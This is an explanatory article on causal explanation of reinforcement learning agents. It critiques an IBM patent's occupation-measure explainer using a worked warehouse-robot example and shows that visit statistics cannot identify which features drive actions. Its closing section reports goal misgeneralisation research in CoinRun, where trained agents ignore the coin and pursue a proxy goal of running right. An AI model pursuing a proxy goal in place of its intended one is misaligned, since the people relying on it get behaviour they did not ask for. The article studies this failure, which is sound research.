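# Do the features of an agent's most visited states cause its actions? Occupation measures and causal influence in reinforcement learning explanations

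## What do "occupation" and "causal driver" mean for a reinforcement learning agent?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program learns by trial and error how to collect as much reward as possible over time. Engineers have applied it to games, robot control, driving and medical treatment, and lately to training language models. Training produces a decision rule, often a large neural network, and the people who rely on it can rarely tell from its parameters why it recommends one action over another. Researchers in explainable reinforcement learning try to supply these reasons.

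One way to explain a trained agent's action is to find the states in which the agent takes it most often and report the features of those states. *Automated Explainer Of Reinforcement Learning Actions Using Occupation Measures* (Zadorojniy and Masin, 2021), a patent application from IBM, describes these features as likely to drive the action. This is a causal claim based on a count, so judging it requires precise definitions of "occupation" and "causal driver".

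### Agents, states and rewards

The agent is the learning program, and its environment is whatever it acts on. At each time step, the agent receives a description of its situation, called the state, and takes an action. The environment then returns a number, called the reward, and moves to a new state with a probability that depends on the old state and the action. Specialists call this a Markov decision process. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) describes the state space as all the situations an agent may encounter, and the action space as all the actions available to it at each decision. A state-action pair is a state together with an action taken in it.

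Zadorojniy and Masin treat each state as a feature vector, a list of numbers in which each entry is a feature. For an autonomous car, the features might be its location, velocity and rangefinder readings, while the actions include accelerating, braking and steering.

The agent chooses actions according to its policy, π(a|s), which gives the probability of action a in state s. A deterministic policy puts all the probability on a single action. Training searches for a policy with a high expected return, where the return is the sum r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … and r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, gives later rewards less weight. At γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35 per cent of an immediate one. *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that the technical reason for discounting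 is to keep the sum bounded when the rewards never end, and adds that practitioners often discount even in tasks that do end. Rewards shape the policy during training, but the finished policy maps states to actions, so it cannot respond to the reward unless the designers have made the reward part of the state.

An invented example, with made-up numbers, makes these terms concrete. A warehouse robot observes three features, each of them 0 or 1: whether an obstacle stands in its path (O), whether a warning lamp is on (L), and whether the aisle is narrow (A). A proximity sensor switches the lamp on. The sensor is good but imperfect, so it occasionally misses an obstacle and occasionally fires at nothing. The robot's policy is deterministic and very simple. It brakes exactly when O = 1 and otherwise drives on. A log of 1,000 steps looks like this:

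| Obstacle (O) | Lamp (L) | Narrow aisle (A) | Action | Steps | Share of steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | drive on | 600 | 0.60 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | drive on | 200 | 0.20 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | drive on | 10 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | brake | 120 | 0.12 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | brake | 60 | 0.06 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | brake | 10 | 0.01 |

Two of the eight conceivable states, (0,1,0) and (1,0,0), never occur, because in this log the sensor errs only in narrow aisles.

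### What the occupation measure counts

The last column of the table is an estimate of the robot's occupation measure, which researchers also call the occupancy measure or the visitation distribution. In its average form, over a run of T steps, the definition is

x(s, a) = (1/T) · Σₜ P(sₜ = s, aₜ = a), with t = 0, 1, …, T − 1.

The occupation measure of a state-action pair (s, a) is the probability that the agent is in state s and chooses action a at a given step, averaged over all steps with equal weight. It equals the expected share of the run that the agent spends on that pair, so the measures of all pairs add up to 1. Braking at (1,1,1) has an estimated occupation measure of 0.12 because it fills 120 of the 1,000 logged steps.

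Zadorojniy and Masin use this form, apart from a small difference in where the sum ends, and offer a discounted form as an alternative. Theoretical work on reinforcement learning mostly uses the discounted one:

x(s, a) = (1 − γ) · Σₜ γᵗ P(sₜ = s, aₜ = a), with t = 0, 1, 2, … without end.

The discounted occupation measure gives a visit at step t the weight (1 − γ)γᵗ. The factor 1 − γ makes the weights add up to 1, so the measure is again a probability distribution over state-action pairs (*Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning*, 2026). If a run stopped with probability 1 − γ after every step, the discounted occupation measure of a pair would be the probability that the run stops at that pair.

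Early visits therefore count for more than late ones, and γ determines by how much. *Interpreting Primal-Dual Algorithms for Constrained Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Tabas, Zamzam and Zhang, 2022) gives the limits of the occupation measure over states. The measure approaches the distribution of starting states as γ approaches 0, and the long-run distribution of states, if one exists, as γ approaches 1. In between, it describes behaviour up to an effective horizon of roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps. For γ = 0.99, the horizon is 100 steps, and those steps carry about 63 per cent of the weight.

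The two forms can rank the same situations in opposite order. Suppose the robot spends its first ten steps at a loading dock and then stays in the aisles. The dock's share is 0.01 under the average form over 1,000 steps, but 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.65, under the discounted form with γ = 0.9. "The most visited states" is therefore an incomplete description unless it specifies the form and, for the discounted form, the value of γ.

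Both forms share a property that matters for explanation. If the policy does not change over time, the occupation measure of a pair is a product,

x(s, a) = x(s) · π(a|s),

where x(s) is the share of time that the agent spends in state s, whatever it does there. *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the relation in reverse and recovers an optimal policy from its occupation measure by division, which works only for states with x(s) above zero. Of the two factors, only π(a|s) describes how the policy responds to the state in front of it. The other factor depends on where the run starts, on how the environment behaves and on the agent's own earlier actions. If the warehouse staff cleared the floor every morning, the occupation measure of braking at (1,1,1) would fall from 0.12 towards zero, and the robot's rule for braking would be exactly what it was before.

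The robot's braking rule uses only O, but the lamp is usually on when the robot brakes because obstacles set off the sensor that switches it on. In the log, the lamp is on in 120 + 60 = 180 of the 190 braking steps, or 95 per cent, and in only 10 of the 810 other steps, or about 1 per cent. An analyst who had the log but not the policy would therefore have good reason to suspect that the robot brakes because of the lamp.

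### Setting a variable instead of observing it

To say precisely what is wrong with the lamp explanation, we need a notation that distinguishes observing a variable from setting it. Structural causal models provide one. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) defines such a model as having four parts: background variables, which come from outside the model and supply the noise; variables inside the model; a function for each inside variable that computes its value from its direct causes and from background variables; and a probability distribution over the background variables. These functions have a direction, so L = f(O) means that obstacles determine the lamp, and the equation can't be reversed to conclude that the lamp determines obstacles.

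An intervention, written do(X = x), replaces the equation for X with the constant x and leaves all the other equations unchanged. Conditioning on X = x only selects the cases in which X happened to take that value, and those cases may be unusual in other ways.

Bareinboim and colleagues use a small model of a clinic to show how much the two can differ. A patient's age U, rescaled to lie evenly between 0 and 1, determines the treatment. Physicians give treatment 0 to the oldest fifth of patients and treatment 1 to everyone else. A patient recovers under treatment 0 if U is below 0.4, and under treatment 1 if U is below 0.4 − Δ, where 0 < Δ < 0.4, so treatment 0 is better. With Δ = 0.1, the clinic's records show that nobody on treatment 0 recovers and 37.5 per cent of patients on treatment 1 do. Yet 40 per cent would recover if everyone received treatment 0, and 30 per cent if everyone received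 treatment 1. Treatment 1 looks better in the records because physicians give treatment 0 only to patients too old to recover on either.

An agent's policy fits into such a model as one more equation, the one that computes the action from the features of the state, with a noise term if the policy is random. Wang, Meng and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Explanation for Reinforcement Learning*, write the action in this way, and theirs is one of several published causal models of agents. For the warehouse robot the two equations that matter are

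L = f(O, A, noise)

brake = O.

The aisle appears in the lamp's equation because the sensor errs only in narrow aisles. In the log, the robot brakes in 180 of the 190 steps with the lamp on, so P(brake | L = 1) is about 0.95. It brakes in 10 of the 810 steps with the lamp off, so P(brake | L = 0) is about 0.01. Under these equations, if a technician wires the lamp to stay on, the obstacles are still present in 190 of 1,000 steps and the robot brakes only in those steps, so P(brake | do(L = 1)) = 0.19. If the technician removes the bulb, P(brake | do(L = 0)) is also 0.19. Intervening on the lamp therefore doesn't change how often the robot brakes, even though the observed frequencies differ by 94 percentage points.

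Agents are in one respect easier to study than patients. An analyst with access to the trained policy has the equation that determines the action and can evaluate it on any feature vector, including ones that never appear in a log, whereas a physician cannot look up the equation that governs recovery. The equations for the environment may be available in a simulator, but for a robot in a real warehouse somebody has to assume or estimate them.

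### What someone may be asking when they ask what drove an action

People who ask what drove an action may want to know what happened in training to make the policy respond as it does. In *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety* (Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2021), an agent trained only in mazes where the type of floor always matched the side of the reward learned to steer by the floor. For the warehouse robot, the answer might be that collisions reduced its reward. Experiments on a finished policy's inputs can reveal such a habit, but tracing its origin takes evidence about the training. The dispute over frequently visited features is only about how the finished policy and its environment produce the action, and even there, "what drove the action" covers two distinct questions.

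One of them is which inputs the policy's output depends on. The answer is a direct effect: the change in the output when one input changes while the others stay fixed. Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, illustrates the idea with employment discrimination. A court wants to know whether the employer would have decided differently had the applicant been of another race or sex and everything else, qualifications included, the same. In his formal definition of what he calls a controlled direct effect, X has such an effect on Y if there is at least one setting of the other variables at which switching X between two values changes Y. For a policy, the test compares

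π(brake | O = 1, L, A) with π(brake | O = 0, L, A)

at each combination of L and A. For the robot the difference is 1 at all four combinations, so the obstacle has a direct effect. The same comparison for the lamp gives 0 at all four combinations of O and A.

The words "at least one setting" matter because a direct effect can depend on the values at which other variables are held. Pearl describes a patient who takes aspirin only when under treatment, and for whom the treatment works only in the presence of aspirin. The treatment has no effect if aspirin is held at zero, but it does if aspirin is held at a positive dose. Similarly, if a robot braked for obstacles only in narrow aisles, the obstacle would have a direct effect at A = 1 and none at A = 0. A direct effect of zero in one state therefore doesn't prove that the policy ignores the feature in general.

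The other question is which variables in the world influence the action, by whatever route. Its answer is a total effect, the change in the action when someone sets a variable and everything that depends on it is free to respond:

P(brake | do(X = 1)) − P(brake | do(X = 0)).

Direct and total effects can even have opposite signs. Pearl repeats the example of a contraceptive pill that is suspected of causing thrombosis but also prevents pregnancies, which themselves encourage thrombosis. The pill could raise the risk directly but lower it overall. In an agent, indirect effects can pass through other features of the same state. In an example from Wang and colleagues, humidity changes crop weight, which changes an irrigation policy's decision. Indirect effects can also pass through time, because an action at one step alters later states.

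A causal driver is a feature with a non-zero effect on the recommended action. The term is ambiguous unless we specify whether the effect is direct or total. The robot's obstacle feature is a causal driver of braking in both senses. The lamp doesn't drive braking in either sense, because its direct effect is zero in every state and its total effect is 0.19 − 0.19 = 0.

The aisle has no direct effect, because the rule ignores A. But the log contains obstacles in 60 of 260 wide-aisle steps, about 23 per cent, and in 130 of 740 narrow-aisle steps, about 18 per cent. Staff may leave pallets in wide aisles because there is room for them. If that accounts for the whole gap, narrowing an aisle lowers the chance that the robot brakes there by 5.5 percentage points, and the aisle is a driver in the total sense. Alternatively, the busiest part of the warehouse may happen to have the wide aisles, in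 which case narrowing them might have no effect. The log alone is not enough to tell which explanation is right, and reading the robot's policy does not help, because the policy is the same in both cases.

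## How does an explainer based on occupation measures choose its features?

Zadorojniy and Masin describe an "explainer", a program that takes a trained policy and an action and returns a short list of features. IBM filed their application in September 2019, and the US patent office published it in March 2021 as US 2021/0073674 A1. Publication is routine and doesn't mean the office has accepted the invention.

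IBM probably holds no patent on this explainer. *Issued Patents All Time*, a list from the commercial tracker Patent Leaderboard, shows 19 patents granted to Zadorojniy, the newest from July 2025, but none for the explainer. Trea, another tracker, lists the explainer only under Masin's applications, though the same page records that a related application by the two men, on simulating states, was granted in 2023. Neither tracker is an official register, and neither separates abandoned applications from pending ones. Even a grant would be weak evidence that the features cause the agent's actions, because examiners judge whether an invention is new, useful and non-obvious without running it.

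### From a policy to a table of states

The explainer takes a reinforcement learning model, an action to explain and two optional numbers, D and L. D sets how many state-action pairs to keep, and L sets how many features to report.

1. Train the model in the ordinary way, which yields the policy π(a|s).
2. Estimate from historical data or simulation how probable each state is at each step, and multiply by π(a|s) to get the probability of each state-action pair.
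3. Compute the occupation measures from these probabilities, in the average or the discounted form.
4. Receive the action of interest, either from a user or from an automatic trigger such as a detected collision.
5. Among the pairs that contain this action, keep the D pairs with the highest occupation measures. A percentile or a minimum value can replace the fixed number.
6. Write the kept states as the rows of a matrix with D rows and N columns, one column for each feature.
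7. Reduce the N features to L, unless N is small enough (Zadorojniy and Masin suggest 1 to 10) to report them all.

For the warehouse robot, let the action be braking and let D = 2. The three braking pairs have occupation measures of 0.12, 0.06 and 0.01, so the explainer keeps the first two:

| Kept state | Obstacle (O) | Lamp (L) | Narrow aisle (A) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1,1,1) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (1,1,0) | 1 | 1 | 0 |

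It helps to see what step 5 ranks. Once the action is fixed, ordering pairs by x(s, a) is the same as ordering states by P(s|a), the probability of being in state s given that the agent is taking action a. Braking fills 0.19 of the robot's time, so a braking robot is in state (1,1,1) with probability 0.12/0.19, or about 0.63. The policy, π(a|s), conditions the other way round, and because it equals 1 in all three braking states, it has no influence on their order. (Zadorojniy and Masin's formula for the policy has the condition reversed too, although the sentence around it describes the probability of an action in a given state.)

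The table is a useful description of when the robot brakes, and it takes little work to produce. Counting takes one pass through the log. The analyst needs no simulator, causal assumptions or access to the network's internals, and the same code works whether the policy is a lookup table or a deep network. Two rows cover 180 of the 190 braking steps. They show an operator that the robot typically brakes with an obstacle ahead and the lamp on, in aisles of either width, and each row is a situation that actually occurred. If the top row had shown the robot braking with nothing ahead, the operator would want to know that before putting the robot to work.

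Zadorojniy and Masin write that the kept pairs are likely to include the states whose features drive the action most strongly, and that the explainer can list the features "to which the action of interest can be mostly attributed". But every state is a vector of all N features, so any pair, frequent or rare, includes the feature that drives the action. Keeping the top D pairs narrows the values that the features take but doesn't reduce the number of features. Unless the explainer reports every feature, it chooses among them entirely in step 7.

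### What principal component analysis keeps

For step 7, Zadorojniy and Masin accept any standard technique for reducing the number of dimensions, and their main example is principal component analysis (PCA). PCA looks for the directions in which the rows of a table differ most. It first subtracts from each column that column's mean, which statisticians call centring. For a direction v, a list of N weights whose squares add up to 1, the spread of the rows along v is

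Var(v) = (1/D) · Σᵢ (v · (rᵢ − r̄))²,

where rᵢ is the i-th row and r̄ is the average row. The first principal component is the direction with the largest spread. The second is the direction with the largest spread among those at right angles to the first, and so on.

A component is generally a weighted sum of features, such as 0.7 times one feature plus 0.7 times another. Zadorojniy and Masin treat the first L components as the L most significant features but don't explain how to pick a single feature from each sum. The obvious way is to report the features with the largest weights.

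For the robot, the average row is (1, 1, 0.5). After centring, the two rows are (0, 0, 0.5) and (0, 0, −0.5). All the variance is in the third column, so the first component is (0, 0, 1). With L = 1, the explainer identifies the width of the aisle as the feature that makes the robot brake, even though the policy does not use it.

This result doesn't depend on the particular numbers. The robot brakes only when O = 1, so every state that can enter the table has a 1 in the obstacle column, and a constant column has zero variance. The same happens to any feature that must have one particular value for the action to occur. Increasing D doesn't help. With D = 3, the table holds every braking state in the log, and the obstacle column is still constant. The first component becomes (0, 0.71, −0.71), a contrast between lamp and aisle that accounts for 75 per cent of the spread. With D = 1, the table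 holds only one state, so there is no spread to analyse.

Under a deterministic policy, all the kept states lead to the same action. PCA therefore favours features that vary a lot while the action stays the same, which is nearly the opposite of what the user wanted to know. For example, the robot's two most visited pairs for driving on have the states (0,0,1) and (0,0,0), which again differ only in the aisle, so the explainer gives the aisle as the reason for both braking and driving on.

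PCA can pick out a feature that drives an action when the action has several alternative triggers. If the robot also braked at closed doors, the table might contain one row with an obstacle and no door and another with a door and no obstacle. The first component would then contrast obstacles with doors, both of which the policy uses. Whether the method is right therefore depends on the form of the policy's rule, which the user is running the explainer to learn.

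Zadorojniy and Masin allow the occupation measures themselves as an extra column of the matrix. For the robot, this column contains 0.12 and 0.06. Adding it changes almost nothing, and the aisle still has a weight of 0.998.

The other variant skips the centring, so a column gets weight for having large values as well as for varying. The first direction is then about (0.66, 0.66, 0.37). The obstacle now has a high weight, but the lamp has the same weight because the two columns are identical. The obstacle's weight also depends on how the feature is coded. If the designers had recorded "path clear" instead of "obstacle present", the column would contain only zeros in the braking states and its weight would drop to zero, even though the robot and its rule would be unchanged.

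### Continuous features and a contrast with other actions

Real sensors mostly return continuous readings, so a feature that drives an action has a small variance, rather than zero, in the states where the agent takes that action. Suppose the robot measures the distance to the nearest object and brakes when it is below 2 metres. If distances in the whole log are spread evenly between 0 and 10 metres, their variance is 100/12, or about 8.3. In the braking states they are spread between 0 and 2 metres, with a variance of about 0.33. The variance of the distance is therefore 96 per cent lower in the braking states than in the whole log, while a feature unrelated to braking, such as the battery charge, has the same variance in both.

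PCA's ranking of the features depends on their units. A battery charge spread evenly between 0 and 100 per cent has a variance of about 833, far larger than that of the distance in metres. If the engineers record the distance in centimetres, its variance in the braking states becomes about 3,333, and PCA ranks it first as long as the two features are uncorrelated. Analysts usually avoid this problem by dividing each column by its standard deviation. If they calculate the standard deviation from the kept rows, every column that varies ends up with a variance of 1, and PCA favours whichever features are correlated. If they calculate it from the whole log, the distance has a variance of 0.04 and the battery charge a variance of 1, so PCA ranks the distance last even though it causes the braking.

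Continuous readings also make it hard to select the most visited state-action pairs. A log hardly ever contains the same real-valued state twice, so nearly every pair has a count of one, and selecting "the D most visited" means choosing among ties. Someone has to group similar states into cells first. Coarse and fine cells can produce different rankings, and Zadorojniy and Masin give no rule for defining the cells.

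The drop in variance from 8.3 to 0.33 is itself a clue, though, because it marks out distance as a feature that differs between braking and the rest of the robot's time. Linear discriminant analysis, which Zadorojniy and Masin also list, exploits clues of this kind. It takes two or more labelled groups of rows and looks for the direction v that maximises

(difference between the group means along v)² / (variance within the groups along v),

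here in its form for two groups. The kept pairs all contain the same action and so form a single group, which leaves no difference between means to maximise. Generalized discriminant analysis, a nonlinear relative that is also on their list, has the same requirement. Zadorojniy and Masin don't say what the other groups should be.

A natural fix is to add the most visited pairs of the other actions. With two pairs for each of the robot's actions, the group (1,1,1) and (1,1,0) is compared with the group (0,0,1) and (0,0,0). The aisle has the same mean in both groups, so it is excluded, which is already better than PCA. Obstacle and lamp both separate the groups perfectly, so they tie.

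With three pairs for each action, the lamp no longer separates the groups without error, because it is off in one braking state and on in one driving state. Only the obstacle still does, so discriminant analysis correctly selects it. This result depends on two pairs that each take up 1 per cent of the robot's time, and a threshold for high occupation is meant to exclude such pairs.

### The examples in the application

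Zadorojniy and Masin illustrate the explainer with two imagined cases. In one, a medical model recommends immunotherapy with checkpoint inhibitors, and an oncologist wants to know what in the patient's history led to the recommendation. The main reason the explainer gives is a blood test that detected PD-L1, a protein that some of these drugs block. The oncologist then confirms in the medical literature that the drugs work against PD-L1.

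If the model recommends the treatment only to patients with a positive PD-L1 test, every kept state contains a positive test. The column is then constant, so centred PCA gives it no weight, and the explainer could reach the answer in the example only by another kind of reduction. The check in the literature shows that the treatment suits patients with PD-L1, but it doesn't show that the model relied on PD-L1. The result would be the same if the model had relied on another feature that these patients tend to share. The oncologist also asks about one patient, but the explainer's inputs are the model, the action, D and L, and don't include that patient's state. Everyone who receives this recommendation from the same model therefore receives the same explanation.

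In the other case, an autonomous car hits and kills a pedestrian, and an investigator selects an action the car took just before the collision. The explainer reports that the decision not to brake or steer away was based on features that did not include the detection of a pedestrian. The investigator then finds in the car's logs that the software had misclassified the pedestrian as lens flare.

I would expect that report from a car with perfect pedestrian detection as well.

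In most of the steps where a car keeps going, nobody is in the road, so the most visited pairs for that action would show no pedestrian, and PCA would discard the pedestrian column because it is constant. The explainer's output would be the same whether the car had failed to detect this pedestrian or had detected the pedestrian and driven on. An investigator can distinguish these two failures by reading the crash log, without running the explainer.

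Both cases are hypothetical, and Zadorojniy and Masin report no experiments of their own. They claim that occupation measures allow efficient and accurate explanations, and they suggest that designers could set D and L from experimental results.

The causal reading matters in practice because the system can, as an optional last step, act on the explanation automatically. If a reported feature comes from a certain camera, a rule may switch the car to a backup camera or stop supplying that type of feature to the model. Zadorojniy and Masin reason that an action under investigation was probably bad, and that a faulty sensor may have supplied the feature behind it. After the warehouse robot makes a false stop, such a rule would disable the aisle-width sensor and leave the faulty obstacle detector running.

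### The same counts without the causal claim

*Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Sequeira and Gervasio, 2020) describes a more cautious tool that also uses visit counts. It keeps three tables while an agent runs: n(s), the number of visits to each state; n(s, a), the number of times the agent took action a in state s; and n(s, a, s′), the number of times this led to state s′. Dividing n(s, a) by the number of steps gives the occupation measure estimate in the last column of the robot's log. The tool uses these tables to extract "frequent situations" and "infrequent situations", either with a threshold or by taking the top and bottom k states. When D = k, the IBM explainer keeps the top k entries of n(s, a) for one action.

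The two methods differ after the selection. Sequeira and Gervasio show people short video clips recorded around the selected moments, without reducing the states to features. They describe frequent situations as examples of the agent's typical behaviour. In a footnote, they say that the clips and the situations in them help users interpret what the agent does but are not themselves explanations.

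They also keep the rarest states in the table, for reasons that the IBM application doesn't consider. A rare state may be one the agent hardly explored, or one so harmful that the agent learned to avoid it. One of their test agents plays a version of the video game Frogger. They gave it a reward of −10,000 for drowning in the river, compared with −200 for their other agents, and less optimistic starting estimates of what its actions were worth. In 2,000 test games, it lost 3,604 lives to cars and 2,396 by running out of moves, and it never got past the first level. Avoiding the river is the most striking thing about its play, but a count of its test games contains no drownings.

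Frequency is only one of their four kinds of analysis. Another, execution certainty, uses the ratio n(s, a)/n(s), which estimates the policy's response π(a|s) rather than how common the state is. They measure how evenly the agent spreads its choices in a state with

−Σₐ p(a) ln p(a) / ln N,

where p(a) is the share of visits on which the agent chose action a and N is here the number of actions. The result is 0 if the agent always does the same thing and 1 if it chooses all actions equally often. The remaining two analyses look for states that the agent values more or less than all their possible successors, and for likely routes from the bad ones to the good ones.

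In an online study, Sequeira and Gervasio showed people clips of three Frogger agents with different strengths and weaknesses. Viewers correctly understood an agent's general ability when they saw clips of both frequent and infrequent situations, but clips of only good or only bad moments could mislead them. This is evidence that visit counts help people judge how well an agent plays. The study did not test whether viewers could tell which feature of a state made the agent move.

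Sequeira and Gervasio also discuss when the counting should happen, which matters for the IBM method too. Counts taken during training preserve the difficulties that the agent met while learning, but counts taken afterwards represent the learned policy better. Zadorojniy and Masin allow the explainer to estimate occupation measures during training, when the policy is still changing and the agent often explores by trying random actions. Unless the explainer corrects for this, the most visited pairs may partly reflect earlier policies that the agent no longer follows.

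Later work on interestingness has moved further from explaining what causes a single action. *Global and Local Analysis of Interestingness for Competency-Aware Deep Reinforcement Learning* and *IxDRL*, a software toolkit, extend the approach to agents with deep neural networks and use it to measure competence, so that human operators can see where an agent performs well or poorly.

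## Can visit statistics alone reveal what a policy responds to?

The IBM explainer fails on the warehouse robot partly because it keeps only a few rows of the log. The complete table of visits contains much more. If a policy reads nothing but the observed state, dividing each pair's occupation measure by the state's total share recovers the policy:

π(a|s) = x(s, a) / Σ x(s, a′), where the sum runs over all actions a′.

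At (1,0,1), where there is an obstacle but the lamp is off, the robot spends 0.01 of its time braking and none driving on. The formula gives π(brake | 1,0,1) = 0.01/0.01 = 1. At (0,1,1) it gives 0/0.01 = 0. The same division at the other four visited states gives 1 wherever O = 1 and 0 wherever O = 0, which is the robot's actual rule.

The division cancels out how common a state is, so frequency affects only how precise the estimate is. If the analyst knows that the policy is deterministic, one visit to a state is enough to show which action it takes there. Otherwise, even if the agent brakes on ten visits out of ten, the data are still compatible, at the 95 per cent level, with a braking probability as low as 74 per cent.

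We can find a feature's direct effect by comparing states that differ only in that feature. The states (0,0,1) and (1,0,1) differ only in the obstacle, and the action changes, so the obstacle has a direct effect. The lamp has no direct effect in narrow aisles, because the robot brakes in both (1,0,1) and (1,1,1) and drives on in both (0,0,1) and (0,1,1). For wide aisles, the log contains only (0,0,0) and (1,1,0), which differ in both obstacle and lamp. A robot that used the obstacle in narrow aisles and the lamp in wide ones would produce the same log.

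### What summaries throw away

Explainers rarely report the full table, because 20 binary features give more than a million possible states. They can shorten it by counting each feature separately. Suppose a robot sounds its horn when exactly one of two doors is open, and the four combinations of open and closed doors are equally common. The horn then sounds in half of the steps with the left door open and half of the steps with it closed, and the same is true of the right door. Both doors look irrelevant when counted separately, although changing either one always changes the action.

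Another way to shorten the table is to drop the rare pairs. In the warehouse log, obstacle and lamp have the same value in 980 of the 1,000 steps. Four simple rules predict the robot's action correctly in all of these steps, and they differ only in the remaining 20:

| Rule | At (0,1,1), 10 steps | At (1,0,1), 10 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Brake if there is an obstacle | drive on | brake |
| Brake if the lamp is on | brake | drive on |
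| Brake if both are present | drive on | drive on |
| Brake if either is present | brake | brake |
| What the robot did | drive on | brake |

Both rare states are needed to single out the first rule. A filter that keeps only pairs with an occupation measure of at least 0.05 removes both and leaves the four rules tied. A longer log doesn't help. In a million steps, the two states would account for about 20,000, but their shares would still be 0.01 each, so the filter would remove them.

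### Two robots with the same occupation measure

Now suppose the warehouse installs a perfect sensor. The 20 steps disappear, and the lamp is on exactly when there is an obstacle, in every state the robot can reach by any sequence of actions. One robot follows the obstacle rule, π_O, and brakes when O = 1, while another follows the lamp rule, π_L, and brakes when L = 1. Both have the same distribution of starting states and the same transition probabilities P(s′|s, a).

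At every step t, the two robots have the same probability of being in each state. The proof is by induction:

1. At t = 0 the probabilities are equal, because neither robot has acted yet.
2. Suppose they are equal at step t. Every state with non-zero probability has O = L, so π_O(a|s) = π_L(a|s) in each of these states. Multiplying by the probability of the state shows that P(sₜ = s, aₜ = a) is the same for both robots.
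3. The probability of state s′ at step t + 1 is the sum of P(sₜ = s, aₜ = a) · P(s′|s, a) over all s and a. Both factors are the same for the two robots, so the sum is too.

Both forms of the occupation measure are weighted sums of these probabilities over time, so each form is the same for both robots.

Any method that uses only an occupation measure to select the feature that directly drives braking will select the same feature for both robots, because their occupation measures are identical. This holds whether the method is principal component analysis, discriminant analysis or a neural network trained for the purpose. But the direct driver is the obstacle for one robot and the lamp for the other, so the method must be wrong about at least one of them. Such a method can at most narrow the driver down to these two features.

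Visit statistics can't reveal total effects either. The obstacle has a total effect on both robots, since it affects the second one through the lamp, but the lamp has a total effect only on the robot that follows the lamp rule. The correct answers therefore differ between the robots, even though their occupation measures are the same.

The order of the steps in the log doesn't help distinguish the robots either, because the same induction works for whole sequences of states and actions. The difference between the robots still matters in practice, because if the bulb burns out, only the robot with the lamp rule drives into obstacles.

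### When visits are enough

Visit counts can identify the features that drive a policy's actions only if the log includes everything the policy takes as input. If the log from the original warehouse had omitted the obstacle feature, dividing the counts would give a braking probability in narrow aisles of 120/130, or 92 per cent, with the lamp on and 10/610, or about 2 per cent, with the lamp off. The robot would appear to brake in response to the lamp, with occasional random lapses.

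Recovering a policy from its visit counts also requires that the policy have no memory. Laroche, Tachet des Combes and Buckman (2022), in *Non-Markovian policies occupancy measures*, prove that under mild conditions every policy with memory has the same occupation measure as some policy without it. *Constrained discounted Markov decision processes with Borel state spaces* (2018) credits Borkar with a proof of this kind in 1988. Laroche and colleagues give an example with one state and two actions, one that repeats the state and one that ends the run. Suppose an agent in this setting counts its steps and always repeats three times before it stops. Without discounting, its expected counts are three repeats and one stop. An agent with no counter that stops with probability 1/4 at every step has the same expected counts. Dividing each action's count by the total gives this second policy, even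 if the counts came from the first agent. The order of events would distinguish the two agents here, since the counting agent's runs always last four steps and a quarter of the other agent's runs end after one.

A similar problem affects logs from an agent that is still learning. Laroche and colleagues show that a single memoryless policy can reproduce the occupation measure of a log collected under many successive policies. An analyst who recovers that policy may be explaining a rule the agent never followed.

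Finally, the features must vary independently enough on the support, the set of states that the agent visits with non-zero probability. To detect a feature's direct effect without further assumptions, the analyst needs two visited states that differ only in that feature and have different action probabilities. To show that the feature has no direct effect anywhere, the analyst must compare states that differ only in that feature for every combination of the other features. The analyst needs fewer comparisons if something is known about the form of the rule. For example, if the analyst knew that the robot's rule used exactly one feature, the steps at (1,0,1), together with the common states, would identify it.

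Letting the agent act freely doesn't guarantee this variation. *Seeing is not Believing*, a 2023 paper on robust reinforcement learning, argues that an agent's ability to intervene through its actions cannot fully remove correlations between parts of the state. The warehouse robot can choose to brake or drive, but neither action switches on the lamp in an empty aisle. An agent can even create correlations by repeatedly following the same paths. According to *Bad Habits* (2023), this can make features such as a timer or the agent's previous actions reliable stand-ins for its position when the policy is fixed. Suau (2025), in *Breaking Habits*, finds that the advantage function, a common component of training algorithms, counteracts this by giving less weight to state-action pairs that are likely under the current policy, whereas ranking pairs by occupation gives them more.

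The choice of formula can shrink the support further. *Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems* (2026) defines the average occupation measure as a limit over ever longer runs. The robot spent only its first ten steps at the loading dock, so the dock's share in this limit is zero. The division there becomes 0/0, even though the log records the robot's actions at the dock.

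### Agents trained on features that never came apart

CoinRun is a video game in which an agent starts at the left of a level and has to reach a coin while avoiding enemies and obstacles. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) used it for an early test of what an agent learns when two features always coincide. They trained agents for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels. Only the coin gave a reward, and it always lay at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. The network's input was the current screen and it had no memory, so the conditions about inputs and memory held. But going to the coin and going right were the same behaviour in every training level.

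Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in the test levels. The agents still got past the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and continued to the end of the level. The researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, where an agent keeps its skills in a new environment but pursues a different goal from the intended one.

An agent that ignores the coin will often touch it by accident, so the success rate needs a baseline. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment on 50,000 test levels. Their agent got the coin in 59.13 per cent of them, and a baseline that only moved or jumped to the right got it in 55.50 per cent. They think the agent's skill at avoiding hazards plausibly explains the gap. Their paper promotes a proprietary algorithm from the company Aligned AI, but this comparison doesn't depend on it. Langosco and colleagues used a different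 baseline, a policy that can't see the coin. Their agents missed the coin less often than that policy did, so the coin may still have influenced some agents slightly.

Evidence from inside the network suggests that the coin has only a weak influence on the agent's actions. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) trained a second program to decide when a CoinRun agent should ask an expert for help. Given the screen image, this program asked for help 11.4 per cent of the time with the coin present and never with it absent. Given only the agent's internal features, it asked 6.1 per cent of the time with the coin present and 13.4 per cent with it absent. They conclude that the agent's internal state may not represent the coin at all.

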